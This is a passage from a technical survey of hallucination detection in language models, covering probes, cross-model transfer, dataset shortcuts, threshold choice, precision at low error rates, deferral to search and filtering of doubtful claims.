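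*Grounding Probes* reports a severe case of this memorising. With default settings, probes that used every number in the hidden state reached an AUC of up to 0.9995 on their training responses, but only 0.79 to 0.85 on test responses. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers raised the test AUC to between 0.88 and 0.89, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well. When the training set is small, either change is worth trying before concluding that the hidden states are the problem.

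Obeso and colleagues also tested their entity probes on worked solutions to maths problems, which contain no entities to check. The linear probes still separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.85 for the smaller Llama model and 0.86 for the larger. This suggests the probes respond to something broader than invented names. But each solution is given the score of its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions have more chances to get a high score. If harder problems lead to longer solutions and more mistakes, length could account for some of the result.

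### From short answers to long ones

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, since a trivia question has one known answer. Training a detector on short answers and using it on long ones would therefore save labeling work. Obeso and colleagues tested whether this works with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using TriviaQA for short answers and LongFact for long ones.

On long answers, probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of the short-answer probes on TriviaQA. Long answers contain many kinds of entity in many positions, while each trivia answer has a single labelled entity. Training only on trivia therefore includes no cases like the Amber Room answer, where the probe has to distinguish a false date from a true one two sentences earlier.

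On TriviaQA's short answers, token entropy had an AUC of 0.94 without any training, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe trained on both kinds of answer. The long-answer probe's small loss on this dataset therefore doesn't make it the best choice for short answers.

Kapoor and colleagues studied a smaller change of format, between multiple-choice questions and questions that the model answers in its own words. They report that fine-tuned detectors generalise to question types beyond the training data, but classifiers on frozen hidden states usually don't generalise well. This difference agrees with the probe's larger loss on biographies. Like their other results, these findings are for questions with a single answer.

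### One model judging another

A detector can also judge another model's finished answers by reading them as input.

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of their five models and tested all 25 combinations of detector and text. The AUC for another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC for the detector's own. Two patterns stood out:

- Detectors built on larger models did better on everyone's text. Larger models also get larger adapters, so greater knowledge may not be the only reason.
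- Every detector did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. A small model may not know enough to recognise that a large model's unfamiliar claim is true.

The training text can also come from another model. A detector built on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well after training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as after training on Mistral's own answers, with differences of at most 0.02.

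*Grounding Probes* reports similar results for a different task, checking answers against supplied documents. A single probe judged text from six models, including GPT-4. Its training data normally included text from all six. Removing one model's text from training lowered the probe's score by at most about 0.02.

A detector may even work better with an outside model's hidden states than with those of the model that wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucinated passage in Mistral-7B's answers to questions about supplied texts. They compared Mistral's own hidden states with those of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

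They measured the area under the *precision–recall curve*, which summarises the share of flags that are correct as the detector catches more of the errors. A random detector would score 0.005, because so few tokens start a hallucination. The best classifier scored 0.242 with SmolLM2 and 0.221 with Mistral.

This is weak evidence about which model's states work best, because the test set had only 57 such tokens and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier once. SmolLM2 did better only when the classifier also learned which labels can follow one another. With the two simpler classifiers, Mistral's own states did better. The result is better evidence that a model has no large advantage in finding its own errors.

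### Whether a model has privileged access to its errors

A model would have *privileged access* to its errors if its hidden states held information about them that other models couldn't get from the text. A detector built on those states should then do much better on that model's text than on other models' text. The cross-model results make a large advantage of this kind unlikely. If detectors built on larger models do better on all text, a large model may well detect errors in a small model's answers better than the small model can.

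A smaller advantage could still exist, because an average over all errors can hide it. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage on factual questions where two models disagreed.

The lack of a large advantage is good news for users of commercial models, who have to probe the answers through an open model.

### Shortcuts in the detector's training data

A detector can score well by using a pattern unrelated to truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues found such a pattern in RAGTruth, a dataset that tests faithfulness to supplied documents (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025).

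RAGTruth includes three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose (data-to-text). The third produces far more hallucinations. The paper's results imply that in the test set for Llama-2-7B, 123 of 150 data-to-text responses contain hallucinations, compared with 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries.

Suppose a "detector" flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses and correctly passes 197 of the 224 others. For a rule with only two possible scores, AUC is the average of these two shares:

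$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{123}{226} + \tfrac{197}{224}\right) = 0.712.$$

This rule doesn't use any information about whether a response is true, yet it scores close to published detectors. ReDeEP, which measures how much a model relies on the documents and how much on its own memory, scored 0.73 to 0.75. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70. When Dubanowska and colleagues split ReDeEP's results by task, the token-based version scored 0.73 overall but only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, which is worse than guessing.

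A detector trained on hidden states can easily learn this shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the hidden states separated responses to these prompts from other responses with an AUC of 1.0.

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier 0.55. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56. But these probes had little signal to transfer, since they reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on. This may be because the researchers had chosen the probes' layer for the mixed data.

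*Grounding Probes* reports a better detector on the same dataset. Its best probe scored 0.894 on the three tasks pooled and averaged 0.859 within each task, so the shortcut added only about 0.035. Without further training, the four probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from another dataset, HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The near-chance transfer that Dubanowska and colleagues measured therefore does not hold for hidden states in general, but it does show that a detector can get a respectable pooled score having learned almost nothing about hallucination.

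The paper also cites an earlier test by Levinstein and Herrmann, in which adding negations to sentences reduced the performance of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to chance. Negation is an easy check for any claim-level detector. If the detector accepts "Andreas Schlüter designed the Amber Room", it should reject "Andreas Schlüter did not design the Amber Room".

### Shortcuts in the model that writes the answer

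The answering model can also rely on shortcuts. For example, it may name Bartolomeo Rastrelli as the original designer of the Amber Room with great confidence, even though this is false. Rastrelli rebuilt the Catherine Palace, so his name often appears near the room's, which creates a strong association between them.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built this problem into small models. They invented 20,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained models on texts about half of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute. Otherwise, the researchers drew the attribute at random from all possible values.

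The effect on uncertainty is easy to calculate for a person the model has never read about. Suppose there are 200 possible cities (an invented number). At $\rho = 0$, the surname gives no clue, so the best guess has a probability of 0.005 and the entropy is 5.30. At $\rho = 0.9$, the city linked to the surname gets

$$0.9 + \frac{0.1}{200} = 0.9005,$$

and the entropy falls to 0.85. The model still knows nothing about this person, but its output now looks much like the output for someone it remembers.

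Detectors based on perplexity, entropy, attention and linear probes all got worse as $\rho$ rose, and most were of little use at $\rho = 0.9$. The probes' failure is more troubling than the others, because hidden states might still have indicated whether the model was recalling or guessing. Wang and colleagues saw the same decline when they taught the invented facts to SmolLM2.

They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to look for the effect in larger models. Here they couldn't control the associations, so they measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector did worse as this overlap increased. On the 20% of questions with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance.

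For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, Wang and colleagues measured only the models' stated confidence and the agreement among ten answers, both of which rose with the overlap. This evidence is weaker because higher confidence would be justified if the answers were also right more often.

### How good transfer and shortcuts fit together

A detector can transfer well between models and still rely on a shortcut. For example, it might flag page numbers in citations because they are often invented, which works on text from any model that invents them. Success on another model's text shows that the signal is shared, but the signal may not depend on whether each claim is true. An outside model could also miss the Rastrelli error, because it has probably learned the same association.

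The scores drop least in the tests that change the least. Obeso and colleagues changed the answering model but kept the LongFact prompts and Claude's labels. On HealthBench, they used different prompts with the same labelling procedure. Dubanowska and colleagues changed both the dataset and how its hallucinations arise.

A rule about the type of task can separate whole responses, but it can't find the one false entity in a long answer, because every entity there belongs to the same task. Obeso and colleagues' detectors judge individual entities, so they can't rely on this shortcut. They could still score higher by recognising prompts that tend to produce hallucinations, since their AUC compares entities across answers as well as within them. Computing the AUC within each answer and then averaging would remove this advantage.

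### Many detectors under one protocol

Studies use different models, prompts and labels, so it is hard to tell whether a detector does badly because of its method or its test. Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors and removed much of this variation by testing them all on the same responses and labels for each answering model. The table gives the AUC of six of the detectors, averaged over eight question-answering datasets.

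| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Asking the model, true or false | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Su and colleagues' classifier | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

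The ranking of detectors changes with the model, so a ranking from one model is a poor guide to the next. The semantic entropy probe ties for first on Llama-3.1-8B but comes last on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from the same family. Simply asking the model beats SelfCheckGPT by at least 0.11 on the two Qwen models, although the two methods were close on the Llama models.

The task matters as much. On Llama-3.1-8B, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier ranges from 0.67 on summaries to 0.93 on tool calls. It also beats perplexity on question answering for all four models, whereas it lost to token entropy on Su and colleagues' benchmark, possibly because Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, so the trained detectors had already learned from labelled examples of the same kind. The table therefore compares the detectors fairly on familiar data but does not test transfer.

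### Newer models

The main results on long answers come from Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2, all released before 2026. Li and colleagues add Qwen3. Wang and colleagues add GPT-OSS, as well as GPT-5 for confidence only. Gupta and Buscaldi used a 2026 model, the small Gemma 4 E2B, but only to process text generated by SmolLM2. This newer model did better than Gemma 2 with one of five classifiers and worse with the other four.

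Detectors may score lower on text from stronger models, whose errors are likely to be rarer and more plausible. Obeso and colleagues' detectors did worse on the larger models' text. The probe in *Grounding Probes* had an AUC of 0.81 on responses by GPT-4, 9% of which contained hallucinations, and 0.89 on responses by Mistral-7B, 56% of which did. These results point to lower scores on stronger models, but they cover too few models, all of them old, to predict the size of the drop. A detector for a current model therefore needs to be tested on a new labelled set of that model's responses.

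### A checklist for testing a detector

1. Split the data by topic, so that related claims never fall on both sides. A second test set from another dataset is better still.
2. Train a baseline on the question alone, to measure how far recognising risky questions can go. Then compute AUC within each answer, where this baseline must score exactly 0.5, and see how much of the detector's lead remains.
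3. Train a baseline on text embeddings of the claims, with the same labels. Such a baseline matched a probe in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments. If it matches the new detector as well, there is no evidence that the hidden states contribute anything beyond the text.
4. Test on answers from a model that supplied no training data, preferably a current one. Have a different judge label them, to rule out imitation.

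## Setting the threshold and acting on the score

A detector gives each claim a score, but someone has to decide whether to pass the claim, flag it, look it up or delete it. The best threshold depends on how common false claims are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Choosing the threshold

Qin and colleagues choose the threshold on their validation claims, then apply it unchanged to the test claims. Choosing it on the test claims would inflate the test score, because the threshold could fit the quirks of those claims.

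They presumably pick the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, since that is the measure they report. In their pilot, 8.5% of claims were hallucinated, or about 85 false claims and 915 true ones in every 1,000. Missing one false claim lowers accuracy on false claims by 1/85, while wrongly flagging one true claim lowers accuracy on true claims by only 1/915. Choosing the threshold this way therefore gives one missed error the same weight as about 11 false alarms. That may suit medical advice, but so many false alarms would irritate users of a writing assistant.

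An operator can set the trade-off directly if the scores are calibrated. Suppose $p$ is the probability that a claim is true, a missed error costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$. Flagging the claim is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,c_m > p\,c_f, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{c_m}{c_m + c_f}.$$

With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed error costs 11 times as much as a false alarm, it rises to 0.92.

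A detector trained on equal numbers of true and false claims needs a correction first, because its scores assume that half of all claims are false. If its score $s$ is calibrated for balanced data, the probability for claims like those in the pilot is given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{915}{85}.$$

A score of 0.5 then means a 92% chance that the claim is true, and a score of 0.2 means a 73% chance. If flagging a true claim is as bad as missing a false one, the operator should flag only claims that score below about 0.085.

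Bouchard and colleagues tested whether a threshold tuned on biographies works for science and geography, and the reverse, using answers from Llama 4. The F1 score for their claim-level methods fell by at most 0.028, but this is weak evidence that thresholds transfer, because F1 here apparently measures how well a method finds the correct claims, which made up about 70% of the total. Calling every claim correct would have scored about 0.81 on biographies and 0.85 on the other set, and the transferred thresholds scored 0.81 to 0.83 and 0.83 to 0.84. Moving a threshold from one scoring method to another can lower F1 much more, in the worst case from 0.70 to 0.21 for sentences.

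### How many flags are right

*Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are really false. If $\pi$ is the share of all claims that are false, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones, which is close to RATE-FT's result. Among 1,000 claims like those in the pilot, it flags 68 of the 85 false claims and 183 of the 915 true ones, so its precision is 68/251, or 27%. On a balanced test set, the same detector has a precision of 80%.

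Obeso and colleagues' best result on LongFact was 72% recall at a 10% false positive rate. They measured these rates on entities, so applying them to claims is hypothetical. At these rates, a detector would flag 61 false claims and 92 true ones, for a precision of 40%. Its balanced accuracy would be 81%, one point above the first detector's, but it would raise half as many false alarms.

Precision depends on the ratio of recall to false positive rate, as *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, points out. The ratio is 4 for the first detector and 7.2 for the second. The table shows how their precision changes with the share of false claims.

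| Share of claims that are false | 80% recall, 20% false positives | 72% recall, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 13% |
| 8.5% | 27% | 40% |
| 30% | 63% | 76% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% |

Biographies in Bouchard and colleagues' tests were closest to the 30% row. If a model makes fewer errors, a higher row in the table applies, and a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. In *HALLMARK*, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right if 2% of citations were fake.

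*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews, of which 20 contained hallucinations. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews and caught all 20, so 7% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.7, with prompting alone, caught 17 and wrongly flagged about three, so about 85% of its flags were right. Their balanced accuracies, 89% and 92%, don't reflect this large difference in precision. With only 20 hallucinated reviews, the recall figures are rough.

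AUC doesn't depend on the share of false items either. Gupta and Buscaldi report a simple classifier with an AUC of 0.90 on data where 2.4% of tokens start a hallucination. The area under its precision–recall curve was only 0.33.

Low precision can be acceptable if a person checks every flag, because reading 272 peer reviews is much less work than reading 1,161. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) argues for high recall when clinicians review the flagged answers, because an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed error. It also notes that a mistake about a polyp can directly affect treatment, while a misnamed landmark is less dangerous. An operator could therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of claim.

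### Sending doubtful claims to a search engine

A detector can also leave some claims undecided. Qin and colleagues use two thresholds, $\alpha_{\text{low}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{high}}$:

1. If P(factual) is above $\alpha_{\text{high}}$, the claim is "factual".
2. If P(factual) is below $\alpha_{\text{low}}$, the claim is "hallucinated".
3. If P(factual) is in between, the claim is "unknown" and goes to an external checker.

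BAcc-unknown, the metric used for deferral, is a version of balanced accuracy that counts every "unknown" as correct, on the assumption that the external checker is always right. For Llama-3-8B on LongFact, RATE-FT scored 85.0% with deferral and 79.6% without it, plain fine-tuning 82.4% and 76.1%, the probe 81.1% and 74.4%, and reasoning before the verdict 80.4% and 74.9%.

A detector that marked every claim "unknown" would score 100% on this measure, so the scores mean little without the share of claims deferred. Qin and colleagues don't report that share. They limit it by choosing thresholds that keep ordinary balanced accuracy above 70% on the validation claims, but they don't explain how they count deferred claims in that accuracy. If they left them out, the search for thresholds could defer almost every claim and score close to 100%. The actual scores of 80% to 85% suggest that they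 count deferred claims as errors.

In that case, RATE-FT deferred at most about 15% of claims, averaged over the two classes and assuming the validation and test results are similar. Deferring 15% of claims at random would have raised its score from 79.6% to 82.7%, so choosing the doubtful ones instead added only about 2.3 points more. By the same reasoning, plain fine-tuning deferred at most 12.4%. Part of RATE-FT's lead may therefore come from sending more claims to the checker. The comparison would be fairer if each method deferred the same share of claims.

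When false claims are rare, it may be better to search for every claim that the detector would otherwise flag, which means setting $\alpha_{\text{low}}$ to zero. The detector that is right 80% of the time would send 251 of the 1,000 claims to search. If search made no mistakes, it would clear the 183 true claims among them, leaving no false alarms, but the detector would still miss 17 false claims. If RATE-FT instead sent 15% of true claims and 15% of false claims to search, and misjudged another 15% of each, it would need only 150 searches but would wrongly flag about 137 true claims. Real search makes mistakes, so neither scheme would do quite this well.

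### How close the detector comes to search

Qin and colleagues say that RATE-FT achieves over 80% of the performance of search. They took their labels from search, so search scores 100% by construction, and RATE-FT's performance relative to search is the same as its balanced accuracy. That accuracy is above 80% in only three of the five settings they tested.

The percentage also overstates how close the detector comes to search, because guessing would achieve "50% of the performance". RATE-FT covers between 47% and 68% of the distance from chance to a perfect score.

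We don't know how its accuracy compares with that of search, because some of the search labels are probably wrong. Grading both against careful human labels would show which is more accurate.

### Stopping an answer

A probe that scores each token can interrupt the model before it finishes a false statement. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA's short factual questions. If any token's score went above 0.5, the system stopped and gave an "I don't know" response. They used the LoRA probes trained with a KL weight of 0.5, which barely change the model's behaviour.

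Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The table converts these results into answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
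| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

Stopping when the score exceeds the threshold removes 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too great for practical use. A higher threshold would keep more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

Long answers would make the problem worse. If the probe wrongly flags each correct entity with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, then stopping every answer with at least one flag would stop 88% of error-free answers containing 20 entities. For long answers, it makes more sense to act on individual claims.

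### Removing doubtful claims

Bouchard and colleagues tested *uncertainty-aware decoding*, a method from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. It splits an answer into claims, scores each one, drops those below a threshold and uses one extra language model call to write a new answer from the rest.

In biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, dropping the less certain half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 0.72 to about 0.90. Out of every 1,000 claims, 720 were correct before filtering. The 500 that remained included about 450 correct claims and 50 false ones. The filter therefore removed about 230 of the 280 false claims, but more than half of the claims it removed, about 270, were correct.

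Accuracy rose for all the models and both datasets. Filtering by agreement with new answers generally helped most, and filtering by turning claims into questions helped least. The accuracy figures appear to cover only the claims that were kept, so they wouldn't include errors introduced by the rewriting.

Always deleting half of the claims would be a poor policy for the LongFact answers in Qin and colleagues' pilot. Only 85 of every 1,000 claims there are false, so at least 415 of the 500 deleted claims would be true. A fixed score threshold would avoid this if it suited the new data.

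Deleting claims also hides the model's uncertainty from the reader. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the shorter answer sounds more confident and may lead people to trust the errors that remain. Their software therefore also returns the original answer and shows each claim's score and whether it was kept. In the Amber Room answer, the reader would see that the reopening date was doubtful and could look it up.

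### What each method needs

Probes can perform about as well as methods that sample several answers while using up to 100 times less computation, according to *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025).

Labelling Qin and colleagues' data took about as many searches as checking LongFact's 2,280 answers directly. A trained detector therefore starts to save searches once it has judged more than about 2,280 answers.

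The table extends the earlier comparison of how many calls each method needs. It again assumes an answer with 25 claims and includes the call that splits the answer into claims. For methods that score entities, it assumes 25 entities. Scoring claims by token probability takes one more call per claim, to find the passage the claim came from. The row for search assumes five queries per claim and a separate call for each step. The table leaves out the labelled examples that every method needs to set its threshold.

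| Method | Access needed | Training labels | Extra model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy, by entity | Output probabilities | None | 0 |
| Token probability or entropy, by claim | Output probabilities | None | 26 |
| Stated probability | Text only | None | 26 |
| True or false | Output probabilities | None | 26 |
| Reasoning, then true or false | Output probabilities | None | 26, most with a paragraph of reasoning |
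| Entailment by five new answers | Text only | None | 6, plus 125 comparisons by a small model |
| One question per claim, six replies each | Text only | None | 176, plus 125 comparisons |
| Semantic entropy, by entity | Ability to restart the model mid-answer | None | 250 short continuations, plus comparisons |
| Linear probe, by entity | Hidden states | Entities | 0 |
| Probe with LoRA, by entity | Model weights | Entities | 0 |
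| Probe, by claim | Hidden states | Claims | 26 |
| Fine-tuning | Model weights | Claims | 26 |
| RATE-FT | Model weights | Claims, with rationales and questions | 26 |
| Search-based checking | Text and a search engine | None | About 176, plus 125 searches |
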